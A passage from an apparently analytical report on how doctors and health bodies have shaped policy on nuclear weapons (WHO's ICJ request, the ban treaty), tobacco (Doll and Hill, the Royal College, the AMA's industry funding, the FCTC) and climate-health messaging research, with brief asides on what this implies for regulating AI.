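Dewes and Green, who both worked on the project, attribute part of its success to the lobbyists' standing as fellow health professionals. This is plausible, given an audience of health officials. But the lobbyists also won the vote against legal advice. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the case, Judge Shigeru Oda complained that WHO's legal counsel had repeatedly warned delegates that the organization could not bring this question to the Court.

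### Why the Court refused to answer

WHO asked the World Court whether, given the effects on health and the environment, a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including WHO's constitution. On 8 July 1996 the Court decided, by eleven votes to three, that it could not answer.

The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) sets out three conditions for a specialized agency's request for an opinion. The agency must have authority to ask for opinions, which WHO had. The question must be a legal one. Several governments argued that WHO's question was political, but the judges replied that a question can have political aspects and still be legal. Lastly, the question must arise within the scope of the agency's activities, and the judges found that WHO's did not.

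The judges accepted that WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, "or of any other hazardous activity", and may take preventive measures. But WHO had asked whether using the weapons was legal, and in the Court's view the answer would not change what WHO had to do, because a burned patient needs the same treatment either way.

In its resolution, WHO had tried to close this gap by appealing to primary prevention, which means stopping an illness or injury before it occurs. It argued that if prevention was the only remedy, health authorities needed to know whether the weapons were lawful. The Court answered that WHO could carry out only the kinds of prevention its constitution authorized, and quoted the 1987 experts' remark about leaving the political steps to others.

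The Court based this on what it called the principle of speciality. Unlike states, which have general powers, international organizations have only the powers that states gave them, plus any others they need to do their job. Within the United Nations system, the United Nations itself is responsible for the use of force and disarmament. The judges reasoned that if harm to health were enough to bring a weapon's legality within WHO's remit, the term "specialized agency" would mean almost nothing.

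The argument about the division of work is stronger than the one about patients. Whether using nuclear weapons is legal makes no difference to treating burns, but it could matter a good deal to prevention, since a legal ban is one way to discourage their use. Judge Christopher Weeramantry, who dissented, thought the question was entirely within WHO's legitimate concerns, because the world would turn to WHO for help after a nuclear attack. Mohamed Shahabuddeen, who also dissented, read the question more narrowly, as being about whether a member that used the weapons would break its duties under WHO's constitution. Judge Raymond Ranjeva voted with the majority but implied that WHO might have got an answer if it had framed its question better.

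The General Assembly did get an advisory opinion. In December 1994 it had voted by 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The preamble to that request, reprinted in the papers of the International Court of Justice, welcomed WHO's earlier request. Western governments had argued that the question belonged in the General Assembly rather than WHO, but most of them opposed it there too. Germany told the judges that the question had only a political answer, according to IPPNW's *30 Years Later* (2026).

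The judges voted thirteen to one to answer the Assembly, with Oda against, according to the ruling's final paragraph in *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2015). The court found that threatening or using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether this would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges agreed unanimously that states have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament and to bring the talks to a conclusion.

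Dewes and Green argue that WHO's failed request prepared the ground for the Assembly's, and that the judges used WHO's evidence on health effects in both cases. The effect on policy is harder to find. IPPNW's retrospective cites Russian military doctrine as the strongest evidence, because the 2014 version limits nuclear use to certain cases, including a threat to the state's existence. But that wording follows the exception in the Court's opinion, and the doctrine also allows nuclear use in response to other weapons of mass destruction.

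A health mandate therefore allows a wide range of work on evidence but much less on law. The phrase "any other hazardous activity" is broad enough to let WHO study what AI does to health and recommend ways to prevent harm. WHO could probably not ask the Court whether an AI weapon was lawful. Its constitution lets it propose treaties on health matters, as it did on tobacco, but the ruling leaves open how far it could go in doing so. A proposal to limit the training of advanced AI would probably meet the same objection, that the subject is another body's responsibility.

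### ICAN and a treaty without the nuclear powers

In 2007 IPPNW launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) at a diplomatic meeting in Vienna. ICAN was a coalition of mostly non-medical organizations. It had a precedent in the 1997 landmine treaty, which other countries concluded without the United States, Russia or China.

Three conferences led up to the treaty, in Oslo in 2013 and in Nayarit, Mexico, and Vienna in 2014. Governments usually discuss nuclear weapons as a matter of security, with each side citing the other's arsenal to justify its own. At these conferences they discussed what the weapons do to people, so countries with no nuclear weapons could claim as much right to speak as those with thousands. ICAN called for negotiations on a ban whether or not the nuclear powers took part.

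By 2016 the large professional bodies had joined in. That year IPPNW, the World Medical Association, and the international federations for nurses and public health submitted a joint paper to a United Nations working group. According to the World Medical Association's *Health Federations Cite Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons in Joint Appeal*, the paper summarized the evidence from the three conferences and called for nuclear weapons to be prohibited and eliminated.

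The General Assembly authorized talks that no single state could block. On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to make, possess or use nuclear weapons in any circumstances. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The nuclear-armed states stayed away. ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. The treaty took effect in January 2021, after the fiftieth country ratified it.

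In September 2026 the treaty had 75 full members, and another 25 countries had signed but not ratified it, according to the Japanese campaigner Kawasaki's *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (2026). By 1 December the combined total had reached 101, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The other NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection, have not joined either.

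### The journals and WHO's new mandate

In August 2023, medical editors jointly published *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War* (Abbasi, Ali and colleagues, 2023). They asked the nuclear-armed states and their allies to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, to take them off high alert, and to urge countries then at war to rule out using them. They also called for talks on eliminating the weapons. They estimated that a war with 250 of the world's 13,000 warheads could kill 120 million people outright and put two billion at risk of famine. According to IPPNW, more than 150 journals ran the piece, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

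The editorial is written in the name of "editors of health and medical journals worldwide", but IPPNW has said it led the initiative. One printing of *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War* lists two authors as affiliated with IPPNW. The authors ask professional associations to join with IPPNW, and they declare no competing interests. The printed affiliations disclose the connection, but a legislator would be wrong to count the 150 journals as 150 independent judgements.

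The editorial also overstates the history. It calls the health community's part in the Cold War "decisive" and cites the Nobel Prize as evidence that doctors helped to end the arms race. But the prize reflects the committee's opinion in 1985, two years before the missile treaty.

IPPNW next sought to bring WHO back to the subject of nuclear war. *Ending nuclear weapons, before they end us*, a second joint editorial carried by 135 journals in 2025, reported that WHO had published nothing on the subject since 1993 and that its mandate on it had lapsed in 2020. IPPNW proposed a resolution in July 2024, and the Marshall Islands, Samoa and Vanuatu became its lead sponsors. IPPNW's *When humanitarian impacts of nuclear weapons became a security issue* (2025) recounts that a Finnish official told Kati Juva, a neurologist who is now IPPNW's co-president, that EU countries disliked her bringing "political"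 issues into a health organization, an objection much like one WHO's members had heard in 1993.

This time the sponsors asked only for evidence. The title of a February draft before WHO's Executive Board still had the words "nuclear weapons and" in square brackets, which usually means that governments have not agreed. By May those words were gone. The text submitted to the Assembly, WHO's *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025), did not mention legality. It asked the director-general to update the reports of 1983, 1987 and 1993 and to report on progress in 2029.

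The Assembly approved the resolution on 26 May 2025. *We need to end nuclear weapons, before they end us* (Zielinski, Haines and Ruff, 2025) gives the vote as 86 to 14, with 28 abstentions, while *WHO Mandated to Update of 30-Year-Old Review on Health Impacts* (Fletcher, 2025) gives 84 in favour. Russia, North Korea, Britain and France voted against. China, India, Pakistan and Israel abstained, and the United States was leaving WHO. No NATO country voted in favour, but Japan, South Korea and Australia, which have not joined the ban treaty, supported the study.

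Britain, speaking for about 16 European countries, objected that everybody already knew nuclear war would be devastating and that no update could change this. It also said the work would duplicate that of a scientific panel the General Assembly had set up in 2024, at a time when WHO was short of money. The objection about cost was weak, since WHO put the extra funding at $330,000 over four years, but the one about duplication was fairer. WHO's last report, however, is more than 30 years old and predates the 2022 estimates of famine after a limited war that the editors cite. In December 2026 IPPNW was still urging governments to support both studies.

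### What a ban without nuclear powers can change

Critics can point out that the treaty binds only countries that had no nuclear weapons to give up. The nuclear powers and their allies believe that deterrence protects them, as Germany told the Court in 1995. Because the treaty rejects deterrence, it gives them no way to reduce their arsenals while keeping some of that protection. Members are still discussing how inspectors would verify disarmament if a nuclear power joined. Meanwhile, the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026.

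Supporters reply that the treaty builds a norm, a shared standard that makes possessing the weapons harder to defend even for countries that never signed. Norms can take a long time to work. Egypt's representative told the Court in 1995 that its first opinion on South West Africa, now Namibia, had taken 40 years to have an effect. But this reply excuses any lack of results so far. A fairer test is whether countries that would have to change their policies to join the treaty do so, and after nine years no ally under American nuclear protection has joined. Full membership rose only from 68 to 75 between mid-2023 and September 2026.

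The first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026, gave both sides evidence for their case. The members adopted a declaration that condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" but also expressed alarm that reliance on deterrence is growing and that states are modernizing their arsenals (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). Addressing the conference for IPPNW, Juva (2026) described destroyed hospitals, radiation sickness and famine, and asked members to keep health experts on the treaty's scientific advisory group. "The science demands nothing less", she said of eliminating the weapons, although many of the governments that keep them accept the same science.

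So far, the treaty may be of most practical use to people already harmed by nuclear weapons. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported that the conference agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. The treaty's members can do this without the nuclear powers, but they put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

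## Tobacco, slow medical associations and a treaty

Governments took decades to act on tobacco, even though doctors could count the deaths it caused instead of having to model them, as they did when campaigning against nuclear war. In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors thought the rise was due to better diagnosis, while others suspected car fumes, dust from tarred roads, or cigarettes.

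### What Doll and Hill found

The physician Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill tested these ideas with a case-control study, which compares people who have a disease with similar people who do not. Twenty London hospitals notified them of cancer patients, and four hospital social workers interviewed the patients about smoking (*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill, 1950). For each patient with lung cancer, the interviewers also questioned one without cancer, of the same sex and age group and usually in the same hospital. Each group had 649 men and 60 women.

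Doll and Hill defined a smoker as anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year, and nearly all the men qualified. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the comparison group, so the odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high in the cancer group. That estimate is imprecise because there were so few non-smokers, but the cancer group also had more heavy smokers. Among the smokers, 26% of those with cancer smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of those in the comparison group.

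The obvious weakness was that the interviewers nearly always knew who had lung cancer and could have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill checked for this by looking at 209 people whom the interviewers had thought had lung cancer but who turned out not to have it. If the interviewers had been exaggerating, these people's reported smoking habits should have resembled those of the lung cancer patients. Instead, they matched those of the other people without lung cancer.

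The patients had started smoking long before they fell ill, so lung cancer could not have caused the smoking, and Doll and Hill could not think of anything likely to cause both. They concluded that smoking was an important factor in the disease. They also reported that patients who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who didn't, which did not fit this conclusion. An American study published the same year reached the same conclusion about smoking. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* notes that German researchers had used the same method in 1939 and 1943, but their work attracted little attention in English until much later.

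Because case-control studies depend on sick people's memories, in 1951 Doll and Hill wrote to every doctor in the country whose address the British Medical Association (BMA) had, asked about their smoking, and then tracked their causes of death. They chose doctors mainly because doctors must stay on the medical register to practise, which makes their deaths easy to trace. By 1954 smokers in the study were already dying of lung cancer more often than non-smokers.

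*Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) reported on the 34,439 men in the study after fifty years, when more than 25,000 had died. Men born between 1900 and 1930 who kept smoking cigarettes died about ten years younger than lifelong non-smokers. Those who stopped at 60 gained about three years of life, and those who stopped at 30 gained about ten.

Researchers knew from 1950 that cigarettes were dangerous, but in the 1980s they still greatly underestimated the danger because nobody had yet followed people who smoked heavily from youth until the end of their lives. A minister who waited to know the full death toll before acting would have delayed for about forty years.

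### How the Royal College changed its mind

British doctors heard about the research quickly, but their leaders did not think it was their job to tell the public. *Medicine and the Public* (Berridge, 2007) traces how this changed at the Royal College of Physicians, a prestigious professional body for hospital specialists. In 1956 a stomach specialist asked the College for a statement on smoking. Its president, Lord Brain, replied that doctors must already know the facts. He wrote of advising the public, "I doubt very much whether that should be a function of the College."

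Robert Platt succeeded Brain in 1957 and wanted to modernize the profession. After a lunch with George Godber, the deputy chief medical officer, the chest physician Charles Fletcher suggested to Platt that the College address smoking. Godber was frustrated that his own Ministry of Health was doing so little and wanted outside pressure on the government, so the College's intervention was partly his work.

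The College set up a committee in 1959. It chose to write for the public rather than for other doctors, and it dropped air pollution from the report, partly because people could avoid smoking but not dirty air. This made the message clearer but also presented the problem as one of personal choice. The College did not publish its separate report on air pollution until the early 1970s.

The College hired a public relations consultant for the launch in March 1962 and held its first press conference. When a reporter remarked that a heavy smoker's risk of lung cancer was only one in 23, Platt asked whether he would fly with an airline if one in 23 of its planes crashed. The committee had concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer and bronchitis and probably contribute to heart disease, and The Atlantic Monthly (1962) assured American readers that its members included "no zealots". By the autumn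 of 1963 the report had sold more than 33,000 copies in Britain and 50,000 in the United States.

The committee suggested seven steps to the government:

- public education
- limits on sales to children
- limits on advertising
- higher taxes
- information about tar and nicotine
- fewer places where people could smoke
- clinics for people who wanted to stop

Ministers chose education. The Treasury opposed taxing cigarettes more heavily than pipes and cigars, officials worried that tax would fall hardest on the poor, and ministers could not agree on sales to children. Lord Hailsham, who led the discussions, assured the companies that it was "not the government's purpose to induce any catastrophic change in smoking habits."

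Education was the weakest of the seven, as the government could have seen from its own research. In a 1960 pilot survey, everyone but one woman of 87 had heard of the link between smoking and lung cancer. Fewer thought the link was proven, and hardly anyone had stopped smoking because of it.

The companies offered to keep their advertisements off television before nine in the evening. Berridge found that the two largest had expected this to halve their advertising costs, but a rival spent more and the agreement began to break down. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, fifteen years after Doll and Hill's paper, and put warnings on packets in 1971.

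In 1971 the College published a second report and founded Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), a campaign group that could lobby ministers and brief reporters all year round. A learned society that publishes a report every few years can't easily do that itself.

### Why the AMA took tobacco money

The United States had its own landmark report in January 1964. A committee advising the Surgeon General, the federal government's leading public health doctor, reviewed more than 7,000 articles and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The AMA did not endorse the report. That month it began a contract with six tobacco companies, which gave it $10 million for research on smoking and health and added $8 million in 1968.

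Solberg (1997) reconstructed the deal in *The Conspiracy Theory and Tobacco Litigation*, largely from documents disclosed in lawsuits. He worked for Doctors Ought to Care, a campaign group highly critical of the AMA, but he quotes the letters and memos at length, so readers can judge many of his claims for themselves.

*Cigarette Producers Donate $10 Million to AMA Research* (1964) reports that the AMA accepted the money "with no strings attached". On 28 February its executive vice president, F. J. L. Blasingame, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, which was considering warning labels. In a passage that the Cry Wolf Project reproduces, he argued that labels would do little good because the hazards of excessive smoking were already "common knowledge". Yet in May the AMA sent its members a brochure that called the main long-term risks "suspected health hazards" and advised, "Smoke if you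 feel you should, but be moderate."

The AMA was already reluctant to speak out against smoking before it received the tobacco companies' money. In November 1959 Surgeon General Leroy Burney wrote in the AMA's journal, *JAMA*, that the evidence pointed to smoking as the main cause of the rise in lung cancer. Two weeks later *JAMA*'s editor called the evidence insufficient in an editorial, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *AMA Takes No Stand Against Smoking*. The AMA's own drug experts had also twice advised against studying the question.

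More plausibly, the money made it harder for the AMA to change its mind. While the AMA ran a large research programme, its leaders could answer every new finding by saying that more research was needed, which was the answer the tobacco companies wanted. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how the companies had been funding science since 1954 to create doubt.

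The AMA also became close to the tobacco industry. In 1968 an AMA official sent the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, suggested wording for a booklet on the "cigarette controversy". The wording described the causes of emphysema, heart disease and cancer as obscure. He enclosed a confidential advance copy of a *JAMA* editorial.

The research also did little to justify the arrangement. The companies' own research directors judged in 1970 that at most half of it was relevant to smoking. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *After 14 Years, AMA Admits the Surgeon General Was Right After All*, 247 of the 795 grants went to members of the AMA committee that awarded them or to their institutions. Those members had a personal reason to keep the programme going, whatever they thought about cigarettes.

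Politics was also a factor. In the early 1960s the AMA needed votes in Congress against Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans that became law in 1965. Many members from tobacco-growing states were conservatives who also opposed Medicare. Mother Jones (1996) dates the political bargain to 1959 and includes the epidemiologist Morton Levin's recollection that an AMA trustee urged silence. Two British tobacco industry researchers who visited in 1964 reached a similar view, finding the AMA "more concerned with safeguarding the financial interests of doctors" than with patients. One of them, Geoffrey Todd, had supplied statistics for the Royal College's report.

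The best document is a 1971 memo in which William Kloepfer of the Tobacco Institute reported a conversation with Ernest Howard, by then the AMA's executive vice president. Howard wanted to end the research programme but was anxious not to annoy congressmen from tobacco areas, because the AMA needed their support "urgently". Solberg takes this to refer to the fight against Medicare, but Medicare had already been law for six years. Howard may have been thinking of newer proposals for national health insurance, though the quoted passages don't mention insurance. The memo is good evidence that the AMA accommodated tobacco interests in exchange for political support from tobacco states, but weaker evidence of what it wanted that support for.

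The Royal College had fewer reasons to hesitate. It did not negotiate doctors' pay, and Britain already had a public health service, so it had no comparable fight in which it needed the tobacco industry's allies. It dealt with the industry, and even showed manufacturers its report before publication, but it had no research contract to protect.

### A weak label and a slow change of position

In June 1964, the Federal Trade Commission ordered warnings on cigarette packets and in advertisements. Congress asked it to wait, then passed a weaker law in 1965. *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention* describes how industry lobbying removed mentions of cancer, heart disease and death from the proposed text. From 1966, packets carried the warning "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health."

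According to *Compromise or Capitulation?*, the law helped the companies by stopping states and cities from controlling cigarette advertising and by letting the companies argue in court that smokers had known the risk. Health campaigners had won a national rule in exchange for stronger local ones, a trade that Congress is now considering for AI.

The AMA responded more to pressure from its own members than to new evidence. At its June 1964 meeting, delegates submitted twelve resolutions supporting the Surgeon General's conclusions. The leadership deflected them with a statement that smoking had a "significant relationship" to lung cancer. By 1971 Howard was privately calling the tobacco programme "a great liability" that was damaging the AMA's image. The funding ended in 1973 without an announcement, and some of the unspent money went to medical students as loans. In 1978 the AMA published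 a final report that accepted the harms of smoking, fourteen years after the Surgeon General's committee had described them.

The AMA's leaders were still cautious in 1982, when the editor of *JAMA* told his staff that AMA executives had urged care with three "particularly sensitive political questions": tobacco, nuclear war and abortion. But the delegates kept passing resolutions, and in 1985 the AMA called for a complete ban on tobacco advertising. In 1993 it co-sponsored a conference whose report, according to *Impact of tobacco industry and other corporations*, reflected a proposed tax of two dollars a pack.

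In July 1995 *JAMA* gave nearly half an issue to secret documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. The five papers did not mention that the American Medical Association (AMA) had taken money from the same company during the period they covered. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *AMA Finally Condemns the Tobacco Industry* argues that the AMA turned against the industry out of embarrassment, not concern for public health. That seems too harsh on the delegates, who had pushed for the change since 1964, but it fits the leadership well. In the AMA's *50 years of anti-smoking efforts save 8 million lives* (2014), the association's president called it a "proud supporter" of anti-tobacco work for the last five decades, although tobacco companies were paying for its research during the first of them.

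### Ridicule and black-edged cards

By the late 1970s some doctors had lost patience with reports and resolutions. Alan Blum, a young family doctor in Miami, founded Doctors Ought to Care in 1977. The group made fun of cigarette brands instead of listing diseases, because it believed teenagers worry more about looking foolish now than about getting cancer at sixty. When Virginia Slims sponsored women's tennis, the group held an "Emphysema Slims" tournament.

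Blum also criticized his own profession. In December 1983 the *New York State Journal of Medicine* published the first issue of an American medical journal devoted to tobacco. It included an article by Blum on the cigarette advertisements that the journal had carried from 1933 to 1953. *JAMA* had also carried cigarette advertisements, including the claim that more doctors smoked Camels than any other cigarette, until members' protests helped end the practice in 1953.

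The BMA made confrontational campaigning against tobacco mainstream in 1984. It gave doctors black-edged cards to send to their member of parliament whenever a patient died from smoking, so that politicians would learn of the deaths one constituent at a time. It also publicized the tobacco shares that health charities and universities owned. The BMA could reach doctors in every constituency, which ASH could not do alone.

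These campaigns cost little and attracted plenty of coverage, but they did not lead quickly to laws. British governments kept relying on voluntary agreements with the industry, and a general ban on tobacco advertising took effect only in 2003. The campaigns probably did more to change what the profession would tolerate, since a medical association could hardly take tobacco money once doctors were publicly shaming charities for holding tobacco shares.

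### What the tobacco treaty requires

National laws could do little about smuggling or cross-border advertising. In the 1990s public health lawyers proposed that WHO use its treaty-making power, which it had never used. Gro Harlem Brundtland, a doctor and former Norwegian prime minister, took up the idea when she became WHO's director-general in 1998. The World Health Assembly adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) in May 2003, and it took effect in February 2005. More than 180 countries have joined. The United States signed it in 2004 but has never ratified it.

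A framework convention sets out general duties, and its members add detail later through guidelines and further treaties called protocols. FCTC members must put health warnings on at least 30% of the main faces of a packet, and the treaty recommends at least half. They must ban tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship as far as their constitutions allow, and protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces and on public transport. The treaty endorses tobacco taxes but lets each country set its own rates. A later protocol deals with smuggling.

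Members report on their progress and meet regularly, but a government that ignores its duties faces no penalty. The treaty has been more useful to governments that want to act and expect the industry to fight back. When Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's tobacco rules, which included warnings covering 80% of each packet, the arbitrators ruled for Uruguay in 2016 and drew on the FCTC in their reasoning.

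Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Under guidelines from 2008, officials should meet tobacco companies only when necessary to regulate them, and in public where possible. They should refuse partnerships, voluntary agreements and gifts, avoid conflicts of interest, and give the industry no special privileges. The guidelines also apply to state-owned tobacco companies.

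Hailsham's private talks in 1962 are the kind of contact this is meant to prevent. But Article 5.3 does not forbid all contact, and the guidelines are not binding in themselves. The duty also falls on governments, so a medical association that accepted industry money for research, as the AMA did, would not itself be breaking the treaty.

The guidelines rest on the premise that the tobacco industry has a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" with public health. This premise is easy to defend for cigarettes, which kill people who use them as intended, but it would be harder to defend for an industry whose products also treat patients.

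Nobody has shown that the treaty reduced smoking worldwide. In a 2019 *BMJ* study, Steven Hoffman and colleagues compared cigarette consumption before and after 2003 and found no significant change in the rate of global decline. Consumption fell faster than expected in rich countries and rose above the expected level in poorer ones. Other researchers found that smoking fell further in countries that fully adopted more of the treaty's main measures. Both findings can be true because countries can join the treaty without fully carrying it out. But the measures may not have caused the larger declines, since governments that pass strong laws may be in countries where people were already turning against smoking.

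### How much credit belongs to doctors

Smoking has fallen sharply in Britain and the United States, where the medical campaigns began. In Britain, 80% of men smoked in 1950 and fewer than 30% did by 2005 (Kinlen, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*, 2005). Among American adults, smoking fell from about 40% in 1964 to about 20% half a century later (Surgeon General, *The Health Consequences of Smoking*, 2014).

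The figure of 8 million American lives saved since 1964, which the AMA publicized in 2014, comes from a study in *JAMA*. The researchers compared actual deaths with a model of how many people would have died if smoking had continued as it was before the Surgeon General's report. This is a reasonable way to estimate the benefit of the whole decline in smoking, but it includes everything that reduced smoking after 1964, so it cannot show how much was due to doctors.

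Taxes have the best evidence behind them. Economists generally find that a 10% rise in price cuts cigarette sales in rich countries by about 4%. Lawsuits mattered too, although they failed for a long time because, as Solberg describes, jurors before the 1990s mostly blamed smokers for their habit. Later cases used evidence from company documents and former employees, and in 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The companies raised their prices to cover the payments, which worked much like a tax. Non-smokers' groups, many of them without any medical leadership, campaigned for smoke-free workplaces and restaurants.

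However, all of these depended on the research, because no government could have justified a punitive tax, and no state could have sued for its medical costs, without evidence that cigarettes make people ill. *Tobacco smoking and the British doctors' cohort* credits the early findings of Doll's group with a large influence on the decline in smoking, which is probably right, although nobody has measured it. Enoch Powell, the health minister in 1962, opposed most of what the campaigners wanted but later acknowledged that the Royal College's report had made the issue clearer.

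The medical associations can claim less credit than the researchers. The Royal College brought the evidence to the public and helped get the government to consider restrictions, but ministers adopted the mildest of its proposals first. The AMA probably delayed action in the 1960s by publicly supporting the industry while Congress was deciding on warning labels for cigarette packets.

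## Climate change as a health issue

Doctors can seldom say that climate change made a particular patient ill, whereas those who campaigned against tobacco could name the product responsible. Heat, hunger and malaria killed people long before the planet warmed, so researchers have to estimate how many additional deaths warming causes. Many of the worst effects are also decades away or will fall on countries that emitted very little. For a long time campaigners mostly presented climate change as an environmental problem, and Americans came to associate it with melting ice.

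### The Lancet commissions and the Countdown

In May 2009 *The Lancet* and University College London published a commission's report that called climate change the biggest global health threat of the 21st century. The commission, led by the paediatrician Anthony Costello, described how a warmer planet leads to illness, including through heat, changing patterns of infection, shortages of food and water, extreme weather and migration.

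In June 2015 a second commission called tackling climate change possibly the greatest global health opportunity of the century. Burning coal releases carbon dioxide, which warms the whole planet, and fine particles, which damage the hearts and lungs of people living nearby. A government that closes a coal plant therefore gets cleaner air almost at once, whatever other countries do about their emissions. The commissioners asked for a rapid end to coal power and a price on carbon, and argued that the remaining obstacles were mainly political.

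They also proposed a body to check on progress, which became the Lancet Countdown. Its first full report, in 2017, had 40 indicators in five groups: the health effects of climate change, adaptation, emission cuts and their health benefits, finance, and public and political engagement. Some measure harm, such as exposure to heatwaves. Others measure what governments do, such as spending on fossil fuel subsidies or how often leaders link health with climate change in UN speeches. University College London leads the project with WHO and 71 academic institutions and UN agencies, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. The health charity Wellcome provides the core funding.

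The 2025 edition estimated that heat killed an average of 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021, and that outdoor air pollution from fossil fuels killed 2.5 million in 2022. The annual reports give ministers figures they can follow from year to year. The heat figure includes deaths that would have happened without climate change, and it also rises as populations grow and age, but a reader could easily mistake it for the number of people climate change kills.

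### The 2021 editorial and the Dubai health day

In September 2021, two months before the UN climate conference in Glasgow, more than 200 medical journals published the same editorial. The editors wrote that the greatest threat to global public health was the failure to limit warming to 1.5°C and restore nature. They asked rich countries to cut emissions faster and to give poorer countries more money. As with the 2023 editorial on nuclear war, the number of journals does not show how many editors reached these views independently.

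The 2023 UN climate conference in Dubai was the first to give health its own day, with a meeting of health ministers. More than 120 governments endorsed a declaration on climate and health, promising to prepare their health systems for a warmer climate and to reduce emissions from healthcare. Funders announced about $1 billion. Health organizations had asked governments to phase out fossil fuels, but the declaration didn't mention them. The conference's main agreement did call for a transition away from fossil fuels in energy, but diplomats negotiated that separately, and it's hard to tell whether the health day influenced them.

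### The early framing experiments

Campaigners hoped that talking about health would win over people who had not responded to appeals about polar bears. Maibach, Nisbet and colleagues (2010) provided the first evidence in *Reframing climate change as a public health issue*. They asked 70 American adults to read a short essay and highlight the passages they found helpful or confusing. Readers liked the sentences about the health benefits of climate policies better than those about the dangers of warming. But everyone read the same essay, so the study could not show that health worked better than any other theme.

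In December 2010, Myers and colleagues (2012) gave 1,127 Americans one of three news articles presenting climate change as a threat to the environment, public health or national security. The readers clicked on every sentence that made them feel hopeful or angry. Overall, the health article produced the most hope and the least anger, although the difference in hope between the articles was only marginally significant. The researchers grouped readers by their views on climate change instead of by party. The two most sceptical groups reacted angrily to the security article, apparently because it linked a cause they cared about to one they rejected.

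Marking a sentence as hopeful does not show that a reader would support a policy such as a carbon tax. *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition* reports that hopeful people are more likely to support climate policies, but that is a correlation, and people may feel hopeful because they already like the policies. The article's specific content may also have mattered more than its health theme. Of those who read the health article, 57% marked as hopeful a sentence about making towns safer for walking and cycling, which many people would welcome even without climate change.

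In *How Americans Respond to Information About Global Warming's Health Impacts*, Kotcher, Maibach and colleagues (2018) ran a larger test and checked whether the effects lasted. In early 2017 they randomly assigned 2,254 American adults to read either eight short essays, on subjects such as heat, contaminated food and diseases spread by ticks, or nothing. Readers rated global warming's effect on health in their community from −5 (very bad) to +5 (very good), and their average rating fell from −1.96 before the essays to −2.49 after. The researchers class this as a medium effect, with a correlation of 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Worry rose by only 0.10 on a four-point scale.

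The health rating fell most among people who called themselves somewhat conservative (by 0.85 points) and moderates (by 0.77). It fell by 0.47 among very conservative readers and by only about 0.3 among liberals, who were more worried to begin with.

Most of these effects had disappeared two to three weeks later. People who had read the essays were still slightly more certain of their view that warming was bad for health, and moderates who had read them were still more worried than moderates who had read nothing. But readers were no more likely than the comparison group to think that government should do more to protect people, and very conservative readers rated the issue as less important than very conservative people in the comparison group did. The summary for general readers states that such information can reduce political differences. The first set of answers supports that claim much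 better than the second.

Kotcher and other colleagues returned to the subject in 2021 with an experiment that varied the content of health messages. Uppalapati, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Public Engagement with Climate Change and Health*, report that Americans responded best to messages that combined the health risks, a solution and a call to act. Information about solutions was the most effective single component. The messages also increased people's stated intention to contact their elected officials. The review lists the experiment among those that found health messages effective among conservatives too.

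### Later trials and null results

Most of this research is American, but Dasandi and colleagues (2022) surveyed about 7,500 adults in China, Germany, India, Britain and the United States. Each person saw five pairs of short messages and chose the one in each pair that made them more likely to support climate policies. The researchers randomly varied each message's theme (health, environment, economy or migration), whether it described a threat or an opportunity, who would feel the effects, and when.

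Health messages did better than average in every country except Germany, where the result was not statistically significant. Environmental messages did better than average in all five countries, so the older framing worked better than its critics expected. Economic messages had no clear effect, and messages about migration reduced support everywhere. Among Americans unconcerned about climate change, health messages increased support, while environmental messages reduced it.

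Because people had to choose one message from each pair, the experiment could not show whether either message would persuade someone who opposed climate policy. It also relied on people's own judgement of what would persuade them. The survey took place in October 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when health was a widespread concern.

Other studies found that health framing had less effect. Bernauer and McGrath, in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, compared the usual argument about climate risks with arguments about other benefits, including health, and found that the health argument made no significant difference to support for policy or willingness to campaign. When McCright and colleagues showed people a health message together with one denying climate change, the health message no longer worked reliably, especially on conservatives. This is a serious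 limitation because people usually hear both sides. Chu and Yang (2020), in *Their Economy and Our Health*, found that a health frame divided American liberals and conservatives more than an economic one did.

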